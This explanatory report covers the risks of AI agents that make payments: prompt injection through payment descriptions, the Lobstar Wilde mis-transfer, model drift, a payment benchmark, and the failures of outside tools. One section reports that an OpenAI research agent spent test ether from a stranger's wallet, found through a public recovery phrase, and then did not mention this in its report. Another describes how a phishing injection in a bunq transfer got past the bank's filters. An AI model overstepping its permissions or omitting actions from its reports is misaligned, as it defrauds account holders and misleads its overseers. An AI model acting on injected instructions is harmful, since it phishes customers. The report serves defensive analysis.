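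*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) reports a small live trial with a similarly modest result. For 11 days in April, a website's operator hid harmless instructions on its pages, asking visiting agents to contact a web address and give their names. Of 48 outside requests, 11 carried the code that identified one of the hidden instructions, but none of the 11 included the agent's real name. Many of the visitors were crawlers that collect pages for search engines and AI companies, and these crawlers have no reason to have a wallet.

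### A two-cent transfer to a bank customer

Small payments can also carry a prompt injection. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme, who work for Blue41, a company that sells software for monitoring AI agents, sent €0.02 to an account and wrote instructions for the bank's AI assistant in the transfer's description line.

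The attack took effect only when the account holder asked the assistant for recent transactions. The bank's software then fetched the list, including the stranger's description, and passed it to the model. The assistant responded with a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message can mention the customer's real transactions, and it appears inside the bank's own app, so customers have little reason to doubt it.

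This was a controlled demonstration, and the assistant did not move any money. The bank already had filters against prompt injection, but Blue41 says they missed the description because it resembled ordinary payment details. The bank then changed the system, and Blue41 confirmed that the attack no longer worked. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar weakness in another bank's assistant, which researchers reached through the references on one-cent transfers. That bank has since fixed the weakness.

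A spending limit on the customer's account does not help at this stage, because the customer is receiving money. A limit on the attacker's account would not help much either. Sending messages to 10,000 customers at two cents each would cost €200, and few banks would question a two-cent payment.

### What a limit on large payments misses

Suppose the café owner from the first section also uses her agent to maintain her website, and caps its spending at $20 a day. If the agent buys the fake licence, she loses $3. The payment is well under the cap, so she gets no warning. She probably won't investigate a $3 software charge, so the agent can pay another such site the next day.

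The scammer collects money from many owners, each of whom loses too little to investigate. Each owner's spending limit covers only that owner's payments, not the combined losses. A card processor such as Stripe can more easily notice the pattern because it sees payments from many unrelated customers to the same new seller. Anyone can similarly check the payments to a cryptocurrency wallet once they know its address. In the library case, Zscaler found the wallet by reading the scam page, not from a victim's complaint.

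Banker advises owners to approve every payment themselves and not to give agents unrestricted access to a wallet. Approval would stop the licence purchase if the owner knew the library was fake. But if she sees only a request for $3 to fix an error on her website, she may well say yes, particularly if she has already approved a dozen genuine charges that week.

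## The Lobstar Wilde transfer: a software fault with no attacker

On 22 February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger cryptocurrency worth as much as $450,000 on paper, when the stranger had asked for about $320. Nik Pash, who built the agent, at first suspected a prompt injection. He later traced the transfer to ordinary software faults, rather than a deliberate attempt to take money as in the Grok theft and the licence scam. He described the faults in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. It is one developer's reconstruction, but he had the agent's logs, and he takes part of the blame.

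### From a long tool name to a lost session

Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. He gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and the ability to trade. Strangers soon created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, and the token's creator gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. When people begged for money in replies to its posts, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the Lobstar token, sent it to them and posted an aloof comment.

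One morning Pash noticed that the agent had done nothing for over six hours. According to his account, this is what had happened and what followed:

1. The agent's conversation contained a tool call with a name longer than 200 characters, the most that the model's provider accepted. Pash is not sure how it got there.
2. A model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent's software sends the conversation again each time. Every request now included the bad name, and the provider rejected it before the model saw anything.
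3. Pash tried to compact the conversation, which means replacing older messages with a summary. But the model has to write the summary, so this request failed too.
4. He started a new session, which begins with an empty conversation, and told the agent to catch up by reading its old ones.
5. The agent found its routine in the logs and took it up again. It did not pick up the fact that its wallet already held about 52 million Lobstar tokens.
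6. Someone asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana network, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of Lobstar tokens, looked at its balance, took the whole balance to be the purchase and sent all of it.

The story about the uncle did not cause the error, though it may well have been false. Anyone the agent chose to help at that moment would have received the same 52 million tokens. There was no prompt injection for a filter to detect, and a list of permitted recipients would have been useless because the agent regularly gave money to strangers.

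### The arithmetic of the mistake

The wallet held B Lobstar tokens before the agent bought q more, which brought the balance to B + q. The agent should have sent q tokens, but it sent B + q, so it overpaid by B.

At Pash's valuation, each token was worth a little under 0.9 cents, so $300 bought roughly 35,000 of them. The table compares Lobstar's wallet with one that held no Lobstar tokens before the purchase.

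| | Empty wallet | Lobstar's wallet (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Balance before, B | 0 | 51,965,000 |
| Purchase, q | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Balance after, B + q | 35,000 | 52,000,000 |
| Amount sent | 35,000 | 52,000,000 |
| Overpayment | 0 | 51,965,000 |

A routine that sends everything in the wallet after a purchase pays the right amount if the wallet was empty beforehand, so tests with a new wallet would not reveal the fault. The purchase raised the balance in Lobstar's wallet by less than 0.1%, so a balance rounded to the nearest million would have looked the same before and after.

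The agent's software could have avoided the error by reading the balance before and after the purchase and sending only the difference, (B + q) − B = q. Using the quantity on the trade's own receipt would be slightly safer, because someone could send tokens to the wallet between the two readings and make the difference too large. Strangers had already sent tokens to Lobstar's wallet once.

Either way, the check belongs in ordinary code. Pash writes that he knew about checking balances before and after a transaction and still had an oversight. A limit of $500 per transaction, like the one Bankr later adopted, would also have stopped the actual transfer while allowing the intended $300 gift, even if nobody had foreseen a problem with balances.

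Pash says that the agent sent every Lobstar token it had, which fits his explanation better than the decimal error that some press reports blamed. In those reports, the agent worked out the right quantity and then put the decimal point in the wrong place. A slip of three decimal places would multiply the amount by 1,000, and the agent did send about 800 to 1,500 times the value it intended, depending on the token price. But a slip like that would empty the wallet only by coincidence, whereas under Pash's explanation the wallet would be expected to end up empty. A check for misplaced decimals would not have stopped the transfer, because 52 million was a correct reading of the balance.

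OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* offers a third explanation. Its AI-generated summary attributes the transfer to the agent misreading the request for a donation. According to Pash, the agent understood the request well enough but misread its own wallet.

### How much the transfer cost

Published valuations of the tokens range from $250,000 to $450,000, but the recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000, or 9% to 16% of that value. The valuations multiply the number of tokens by the latest price, which applies only to small trades. The recipient was trying to sell about 5% of all Lobstar tokens, and each sale lowered the price of the next.

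Pash probably could not have sold the tokens for $450,000 either, though a patient seller might have got more than $40,000. He had not paid for them. By his account, the wallet held over $300,000 at the end of the day, compared with the $50,000 he had put in, partly because the publicity set off a burst of trading and the wallet earned a fee on each trade.

So the headline figure overstates the harm. That is little reassurance, though, because the agent's error had nothing to do with how easily the tokens could be sold. If the wallet had held $450,000 in a currency pegged to the dollar, and the agent had topped it up and misread the balance in the same way, the recipient could have kept nearly all of it.

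### Three layers of memory

OpenClaw, as Pash describes it, gives an agent three layers of memory:

- The conversation, which is what the model sees when it responds. OpenClaw also saves it in a transcript file.
- Text files that OpenClaw puts in front of the model at the start of each session. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's character, and others hold notes.
- A search index of those text files, which lets the agent look up its notes by meaning.

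The text files and the index survived the reset, so the agent came back with its personality and tools intact. But it had never written down that its wallet held a large gift of tokens. According to Pash, this did not seem like the kind of thing one writes down. The index covered only what was in the files, so it had no record of the gift either.

This knowledge was probably still on disk, although Pash says that it existed only in the dead session. OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* explains that a reset starts a new transcript file, and the agent read the old transcripts while catching up. The agent could open the old file, but the provider would no longer accept it as a live conversation. A routine that the agent had repeated many times would stand out in such a log, but the gift might have appeared only in the result of a balance check or two.

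The agent could also look up its balance at any time, and it did. What it lacked was the history that explained the number.

Developers have few good ways to test for this. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, examined 15 public benchmarks for agents and found that none does all four of the following: change part of an agent's set-up, keep its stored memories, measure the effect on its other abilities, and repeat this for users with different histories. Most memory tests measure whether an agent can recall a fact, and Lobstar would have done well on many of them because it could recall its books, pictures and habits.

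### The safeguard that waited for a full conversation

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so before a long conversation reaches the limit, OpenClaw compacts it into a summary. The summary can leave out details. To guard against this, OpenClaw first runs a "memory flush", a hidden step that tells the model to save anything important to a file.

OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush* gives an example for a model that can take in 32,768 tokens (pieces of text, not cryptocurrency). OpenClaw reserves 8,192 of them, so it has to compact the conversation at 24,576. The memory flush starts 4,000 tokens earlier, at 20,576. It also starts if the transcript reaches about two megabytes, in case the token count is out of date.

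Both triggers measure how full the conversation is. Lobstar's conversation became unusable because of one bad message, so the flush never ran. The flush is a clear example of a named-risk safeguard. Its designers expected agents to lose information through compaction and protected them against that, but Lobstar lost the same information in a different way.

Adding a crash as a third trigger would not be enough, because the flush is itself a request to the model, and in this case the provider was rejecting every request that contained the conversation. Even a flush that ran on time might have missed the crucial fact, because the model selects what to save. For an agent with a wallet, ordinary code that records every deposit and payment as it happens would be more reliable.

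An agent can also lose its conversation without a crash. By default, OpenClaw now starts a new session with the first message after 4 a.m. each day, so an agent that keeps important facts only in its conversation is likely to lose them overnight.

### Repairs to OpenClaw

Pash believed that a newer version of OpenClaw had already fixed the tool-name fault. The closest match is version 2026.2.22, which began checking the length of tool names before saving them and again before sending old messages to the provider. According to the release notes, this stops malformed names from poisoning sessions. But that version is dated 23 February in OpenClaw's changelog, so if this is the fix Pash meant, it came out a day too late for him.

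The repair was narrow, and in May OpenClaw had to fix a similar problem in another field, where over-long tool IDs in old messages stopped sessions from resuming with GitHub Copilot. Providers have different rules about what they accept, so a stored conversation can become invalid in many ways. Mistral, for example, requires tool IDs of exactly nine letters and digits. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene* describes a broader approach, in which the software adjusts old messages to suit each provider and can repair a damaged transcript file before loading it, keeping a backup of the original.

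Owners get such repairs only if they keep updating, and OpenClaw changes fast. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counts 602 security advisories for it between 31 January and 15 May 2026, or nearly six a day. These advisories concern security holes, so they are weak evidence of how often sessions crash. They make it hard to recommend staying on an old version, but updates are also risky, as when Bankr lost its protection against Grok in a rewrite.

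### What audits of agent bugs have found

Many developers build agents on frameworks, which are packages of ready-made code for connecting a model to tools and memory. Three studies published in 2026 sorted bugs in these frameworks, or in agents built with them, by cause and symptom.

*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 5,669 bug reports from five frameworks. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) covers only bugs that developers had fixed. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) covers mistakes in the agents themselves, mostly from questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and code on GitHub.

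| Study | Bugs studied | Commonest specific cause or type | Share that crash or raise an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 5,669 reports, with percentages from a sample of 1,000 | Wrong configuration, 18.9% | 5.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 409 fixed bugs | Cases the programmer did not provide for, 12.5% | 54% |
| Islam and colleagues | 1,268 posts and code samples | Faulty logic, 22.6% on Stack Overflow and 30.2% on GitHub | 60.6% on Stack Overflow, 47% on GitHub |

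Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between the figures in the last column, which is especially surprising because the first two studies have four frameworks in common. Zhang and colleagues count any bug in which the framework raises an error. Zhu and colleagues reserve "crash" for a program that stops or cannot do its main job, and put 76% of their sample under "incorrect functionality", which covers wrong and missing results. Selection may matter too, because a bug that produces an error message is easier to find and fix, so it is more likely to end up in a collection of fixed bugs.

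Neither figure is therefore a reliable estimate of the share of agent bugs that are silent. But all three studies find many bugs that give wrong results without stopping the program, and for an agent that makes payments these are more worrying than crashes.

Two examples from Zhang and colleagues show how such a bug could affect spending. The framework AutoGen sent several sets of standing instructions to Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the model responded only to the last, so an owner's spending rule in an earlier set would have had no effect. In another 14 of the 409 bugs, a framework silently ignored a setting that the user had chosen. If that setting were a spending limit, the owner would wrongly believe it was in force.

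Lobstar's session stopped because the framework sent the model's provider something it did not accept, a type of fault that accounts for 25 of the 409 bugs. The code that connects a framework to models had more bugs than any other part, but developers added a test to only 47% of their fixes there, compared with 66% of fixes to the code that coordinates agents and tasks. Such faults are hard to test for because many appear only when the model produces an unusual response. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) treats bugs that depend on a particular model response as a separate category.

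These categories describe symptoms and causes, not the money at stake. An auditor would probably classify Lobstar's fault as an error that stopped the program. The agent lost nothing during the six hours it was stuck, and the loss came after Pash had got it running again.

### How a retry pays twice

Another common way to recover from an error is to try again, which is harmless for a price lookup but can be expensive for a payment.

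Suppose the café owner's agent sends $4 for a set of coffee prices. The payment service moves the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation comes back. The agent's software cannot tell this from a payment that never arrived. If the agent pays again, the café owner may spend $8 on $4 worth of data, and if it gives up, she may have spent $4 and received nothing. The "pending" status in x402 creates the same dilemma.

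The security company Halborn warns of a worse version, in which each payment succeeds but a later step fails. An agent that restarts the whole task after each failure can repeat the payment until the wallet is empty.

The usual remedy is a unique request key, called an idempotency key. The buyer's software gives each order a long random number and sends it with the payment. The payment service records the number along with the result. If a second request arrives with the same number, the service returns the first result without moving any money. The café owner's agent can then retry the order repeatedly, and she still pays only $4.

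This works only if the payment service supports such keys and the buyer's software uses the same key for every attempt at the same order. Agents make the second condition harder to meet. A model that retries after an error makes a new tool call, and if the software creates a new key for each call, the retry will look like a new order. The key has to be tied to the purchase the owner asked for. The software also needs a way to recognise a genuine second purchase, such as when the café owner wants the same data again next month.

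The key also has to survive a crash, so the software should save it outside the conversation before sending the payment. Otherwise an agent that loses its session, as Lobstar did, could find an unfinished order in its logs and pay for it again under a new key.

Retry limits offer weaker protection. On 21 February, OpenClaw (2026) capped a previously unlimited internal retry loop at 32 to 160 attempts, depending on the set-up. If every attempt included a $4 payment, even the lower cap would allow $128 of spending on one order. Duplicates can also occur without a retry. Version 2026.2.22 fixed a fault that could run the same add-on code twice in one turn, which could duplicate calls to outside services, according to the release notes.

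A request key would not have helped Lobstar, which sent its tokens only once. It also does not protect a buyer from a dishonest seller who claims the first payment failed and asks for another. If the buyer's agent believes the seller, it will place a new order with a new key.

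## When the model behaves differently from the one that was tested

Whether an agent believes a seller who asks for a second payment depends on the model. Suppose the café owner has tested her agent against such a seller and it refused to pay. Her test covers the model she used, as its provider was running it that day. It can go out of date in three ways:

- She swaps the model for another, usually because the new one is cheaper or more capable. She knows when this happens and can test first.
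- The provider updates the model but keeps its name. Her code asks for the same model and gets a different one.
- The provider's serving system, meaning the machines and software that run the model, develops a fault. The model is the same, but some of its answers get worse.

### Updates under an unchanged name

The best-known early study of such updates is now mostly of historical interest. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version to think step by step and say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Half of the numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

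The June version of GPT-4 had largely stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called 98.7% of the numbers composite, which gives a score of about 50% when half of them are prime, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean it had become that much worse at arithmetic. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same months, from 49.6% to 76.2%. For an agent with a wallet, the lapse in following instructions is the main worry, because the owner's spending rules are often instructions too.

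Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a larger reversal in ChatGPT-5. They compared their own tests from October 2025 with another project's tests from August. Both sets of tests used the same 14 opening prompts and the same model name. In August, the model's harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging delusions, outweighed its helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing with the user, by about ten to one. In October the ratio was roughly the reverse. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates, so a difference in method is less likely to explain the change.

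The sample was small, the conversations had nothing to do with money, and the change was an improvement. But a developer using the model name gpt-5-chat-latest would have had no sign of the change. A provider can point a name like that at a new version at any time. OpenAI's API offered the two GPT-4 versions of 2023 as separate snapshots, so developers could choose between them. If the provider offers fixed versions, an owner who requests one can at least decide when to switch.

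### Faults in the serving system

A fixed version is no help if the provider runs it badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models intermittently worse in August and early September 2025:

- From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour two days later.
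- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made models produce text that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious errors in code.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for particular chips. The fault sometimes removed the likeliest next word from the model's options.

About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong server. Their next messages tended to go there too, so one user could get a run of poor answers while another noticed nothing.

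The compiler fault appeared after Anthropic lost a protection it still needed, as Bankr did with its block on Grok. Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug.

Anthropic's tests missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A shopping agent can't reverse a settled x402 payment the way a coding agent can correct a bad line on its next attempt.

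The café owner's own tests would probably have missed them too. If each request had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a set of 50 test requests would have a 67% chance of missing the routing bug entirely. She would need about 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, and even then the answer might look fine. Her risk also depended on where she bought access, since on Amazon's cloud service the bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

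A later case involved the software between the model and the user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

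Developers who called the model directly through the API were unaffected, but some who built agents with the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's ready-made package, got different behaviour from the same model. The deleted reasoning would be the most dangerous of the three for a shopping agent. The affected agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, so a shopping agent that had decided to avoid a seller might no longer have a record of the reason.

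Anthropic's tests missed these problems as well. According to InfoQ (2026), its staff were using different builds from the public, the deletion bug appeared only in old sessions, and the tests were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality that the length instruction caused. A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms match closely.

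An owner could use the same method on payments, for example by counting how often the agent checks its past purchases before it pays. If that falls from nine times in ten to five in ten, the agent's behavior has changed, even if no money has gone missing yet.

Providers sometimes report a problem before they know its cause. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on its status page, about an incident affecting its API, and at first said only that it was investigating. "Degraded" could mean slow responses or errors rather than worse decisions, so an owner can't tell from such a notice whether to stop her agent from spending.

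### Twelve models and 80 payment tasks

Swapping models is the change an owner controls. The best evidence of how it can affect an agent's spending comes from *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), in which Chen, Hsieh and Fu gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks. All three authors work for BlockRun, which runs a gateway that connects agents to models.

In a typical task, a client asks the agent to calculate a figure, such as the combined value of several companies, and sets a budget of a few cents for buying the data. The agent chooses among simulated sellers, pays them in real USDC through x402, and submits an answer with an expense report. Some sellers are dishonest and may quote more than their listed price, demand a second payment for something the agent has already bought, or deliver the wrong data.

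Ordinary code then compares the payments on the blockchain with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the expense report, so an agent can't pass just by writing a convincing report.

Of 960 runs, 175 failed. Duplicate payments were the main reason for 55 failures, and paying above the listed price for another 55. The rest included wrong answers, incorrect expense reports and runs that never finished. The table separates the 54 tasks that mainly test calculation or budgeting from the 26 adversarial ones, which mainly test whether the agent resists dishonest sellers.

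| Model | Calculation and budget tasks passed (of 54) | Adversarial tasks passed (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 45 | 16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 48 | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51 | 7 |
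| GPT-6 Luna | 34 | 2 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did almost as well as Opus 5.5 on the calculation and budget tasks, but it passed only 7 adversarial tasks, while Opus passed 25. An owner who tested both models only with honest sellers would have seen hardly any difference.

### Swapping Opus 5.5 for Sonnet 5.5

Across all the models, sellers asked 108 times for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and the agent paid 52 times. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each received nine such requests. Opus refused all nine and Sonnet paid all nine.

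Chen, Hsieh and Fu describe one of these cases, in which the budget was 2.4 cents and both agents had already made 12 purchases at 0.1 cents each. One seller then asked for another 0.1 cents for a company filing. Opus refused and bought the filing from a different seller for 1 cent, while Sonnet paid the first seller again.

Sonnet therefore spent 1.3 cents in total and Opus 2.2 cents. Both were within budget, and an owner comparing the totals would have preferred Sonnet. A spending cap would not have stopped the duplicate payment, and an alarm for unusually high spending would have been more likely to go off for Opus.

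One could defend Sonnet for paying twice, because that was the cheaper way to get the filing. The benchmark does not establish whether Sonnet compared the costs or failed to check its receipts. If it compared the costs, an instruction never to pay twice might be enough, but an agent that doesn't check its receipts could try to follow that instruction and still pay again because it missed the first payment.

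Switching from Opus to Sonnet might still save the café owner money. Including the cost of running the model, a payment task cost 76 cents on average with Opus and 44 cents with Sonnet, a saving of about 33 cents before rounding. A second payment for her $4 coffee data would cancel the savings from about 12 tasks, so Sonnet would cost her more if more than about one purchase in 12 involved a seller who asks twice. This assumes that the seller stops at two payments. A seller who discovers that an agent always pays again has little reason to stop.

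Price does not reliably indicate how well a model resists attacks, though. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* puts the model's price per token at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's, and both passed all 26 adversarial tasks. An owner who switched from Astra to Sol would have cut the average cost of a task by 77% without losing any protection that the benchmark measured. GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much per token as GPT-6.1 Sol, but it passed only two of the 26 tasks.

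### How far the benchmark's results go

Each model attempted each task only once, the same weakness as in Zscaler's test of the fake licence page, so small gaps such as 26 against 25 are not meaningful. The split between Opus and Sonnet is much too large to dismiss as chance. If the model made no difference to which nine of the 18 requests ended in payment, the chance of all nine falling to the same model would be about 1 in 24,000. The requests resembled each other, so they are not 18 independent trials, but the two models clearly behaved differently in this set-up.

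The small sums are a more serious limitation, because these tasks don't show whether an agent that pays 0.1 cents twice would also pay $400 twice. The sellers were also simulated, and each result applies to a model with particular settings, so a different instruction from the owner could change the result.

BlockRun sells access to models, so it gains if customers think that choosing the right one takes careful measurement. It publishes example tasks and purchase records, which lets others check some of the grading. Its headline measure of waste, which ranges from $21.0 to $70.8 per $100, needs more caution. For Claude Fable 5.2, more than $19 of the $21 is the cost of running the model on research answers that lost marks, and none of it went to dishonest sellers.

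The benchmark also compares different models at one time, so it cannot show how often a single model changes. The closest it comes is comparing two successive versions, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, which passed 20 and 25 adversarial tasks respectively. Some of that improvement may be luck, because each task was run only once.

### An agent that spent from a stranger's wallet

On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research agent spent cryptocurrency that nobody had given it, unlike the models in the benchmark, which spent a client's money. No dishonest seller or other attacker had prompted it to do so. The model belonged to the GPT-5.6 Sol family and was still in training. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the incident on 25 September while reviewing old runs.

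The task was to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and get its contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Putting a contract on Sepolia requires a fee in test ether, which has no market value. According to OpenAI's misalignment report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company had "supplied no funded wallet" and had not permitted the model to spend from an account it found itself.

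The agent then did the following:

1. It tried to get free test ether from faucets, services that hand it out to developers, and failed.
2. It turned to recovery phrases that developers had made public. A recovery phrase is a list of words that works like a password and gives control of a wallet.
3. It wrote a script to check 362 addresses linked to such phrases, and found one with enough test ether.
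4. It considered whether using the money was ethical, and concluded that funds behind a public phrase were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia ether was worthless. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes this part of its reasoning.
5. It signed the transaction with the wallet's key, and the network charged the fee to that wallet.
6. It reported that the task was finished, without mentioning the wallet or the spending.

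Some coverage makes this sound worse than it was. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* points out that the agent moved no ether to another wallet and that the only cost was the fee. Engadget writes that the agent hid what it had done, but the OpenAI passage it quotes says only that the agent "did not disclose" it. The omission may have been deliberate, or the agent may have left the detail out as unimportant.

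The case does not show that the model would have taken money with real value. The model's stated justification depended on the ether being worthless and the phrase being public, and neither would be true of a customer's bank account. The case also does not show how common such behaviour is. According to The Paypers, OpenAI said its earlier disclosures were not meant to indicate frequency. OpenAI has not compared the model with an earlier version on the same task, so the incident is not evidence that an update made the behaviour worse.

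It does show that a model can recognise that an action may need permission and then decide for itself that it can go ahead. OpenAI said the model substituted "its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission". As in the Lobstar case, there was no injected prompt for a filter to detect.

A spending limit on the owner's wallet would not have helped either, because the money came from someone else's wallet. Limiting what the agent could reach would have worked, and OpenAI says it has since added safeguards to prevent live internet access in cases like this. The agent's incomplete report was a separate problem, because an owner who relied on it would have believed that the task cost nothing, even though the public record of the Sepolia network showed the payment.

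### What re-testing before a switch can catch

Testing a new model before using it can catch problems. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests found it more capable but worse at staying within limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, improved, failing 4.3% of a safety test for agents that operate computers, compared with 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. An owner therefore can't tell much from a higher version number about whether the new model will follow her rules.

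The provider's tests don't cover her particular tools and instructions. Zang, in *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, describes a customer whose agent resisted 94% of prompt injections with GPT-4o and 71% after an upgrade to GPT-4.1. Zang thinks the newer model resisted fewer because it followed instructions more literally, including those planted in documents. If so, the improvement in following instructions caused the problem. This is one undated example with old models, from a company that makes testing software, and Zang does not give the number of tests. But the explanation is plausible, and a re-test found the fault.

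Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing a model with itself before comparing it with a new one, to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If the old model passes 92 of 100 tasks on Monday and 88 on Tuesday, a new model's score of 89 is no evidence of a difference. Kaplan also recommends giving both models the same questions and stating how large a change the test could have missed.

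An average can hide an important change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interested behaviour changed after harmful training, but an overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not. Sonnet 5.5's good results with honest sellers would similarly raise its average, so the café owner should score its results with dishonest sellers separately.

She should also test with the reasoning settings she will use. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice with varying shares of subtly harmful content. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan deliberately damaged a small model, so the result may not carry over to large commercial ones. Still, owners often reduce reasoning to save money, and Anthropic's March 2026 change reduced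 it by default.

The choice of tasks matters more than their number when two models differ as starkly as Opus and Sonnet did. A few tests with a seller who asks for a second payment would have exposed the difference, if the owner had thought to include them. The OpenAI case suggests another test, in which the owner gives the agent a job that it cannot finish with the money and permissions it has, and sees whether it stops. In both tests she should grade the agent on the payment records rather than on its own report.

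Rarer failures take many more runs to detect. She needs 29 runs of the same test to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that happens one time in ten. For a mistake that happens one time in a hundred, she needs 299 runs, which would cost about $130 at Sonnet's average of 44 cents a task. Spending that much is sensible for a company whose agents make thousands of purchases a day, but not for a café that spends $5 a month on coffee prices.

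The results also apply to real purchases only if the agent treats test purchases the same way. Kaplan found no sign that recognisable test questions had distorted his results, but could not rule it out. A re-test before a switch cannot detect changes the provider makes afterwards. Repeating a short set of test purchases every day would catch an update as drastic as the one to GPT-4 in 2023, but probably not a serving fault that affects one request in 125.

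## When an outside service changes: three experiments

The café owner's daily test purchases would also catch some changes in the outside services her agent uses. The harm from such a change depends largely on whether it produces an error message.

### From dollars to cents

Suppose the agent pays suppliers through a payment company's API. To send $4, it makes a request with the "amount" field set to 4. The company then changes the field's unit from dollars to cents.

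The company could rename the field "amount_cents" and reject any request that uses the old name. The agent's next payment would fail loudly, with a message such as "unknown field: amount". No money would move, and the agent could look up the new name and send 400.

The company could also keep the name "amount" and start reading the number as cents. The agent would send 4, the supplier would receive 4 cents, and the company would reply that the payment had succeeded. The agent would then report that it had paid $4. This is a silent failure, and the café owner would probably hear about it from the supplier.

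A silent failure in the other direction costs more. If the supplier's price list switched to cents while the payment company still counted in dollars, the agent would read a $4 price as 400 and send $400.

Software can check automatically that a message has the right format, but such a check would accept either 4 or 400, since both are valid numbers. In the blog post *The Tool Version Bump Your Agent Quietly Adapted To*, Pan (2026) warns teams not to confuse a format check with a test of what the fields mean.

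The same change can cause an error for some payments and send the wrong amount for others without warning. If the new version accepts only whole numbers of cents and the agent still sends dollars, a payment of $4.50 produces an error, while a payment of $4 goes through as 4 cents.

### What agents notice when a tool fails

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice each kind of failure. The experiment used 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of how well models use tools. Each task takes several steps in simulated services such as a trading platform or a travel booking site. Kraishan tested six models, in three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and a related model without that step.

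In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong and all later calls worked normally. There were four faults:

- The call ended with a timeout error.
- The tool disappeared, and the agent received a message that it was unavailable.
- An input field changed its name, so the tool rejected the call with an "unknown argument" error.
- The call succeeded but returned a wrong value in the right format. For example, Kraishan moved a number by 20 to 60% or dropped an item from a list.

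There were 1,920 trials, including 384 without a fault. In some of the others, the fault never took effect, usually because the agent did not call the affected tool. Excluding those left 1,694 trials to analyse.

| What happened to the tool call | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed input field | 284 | 91.2% |
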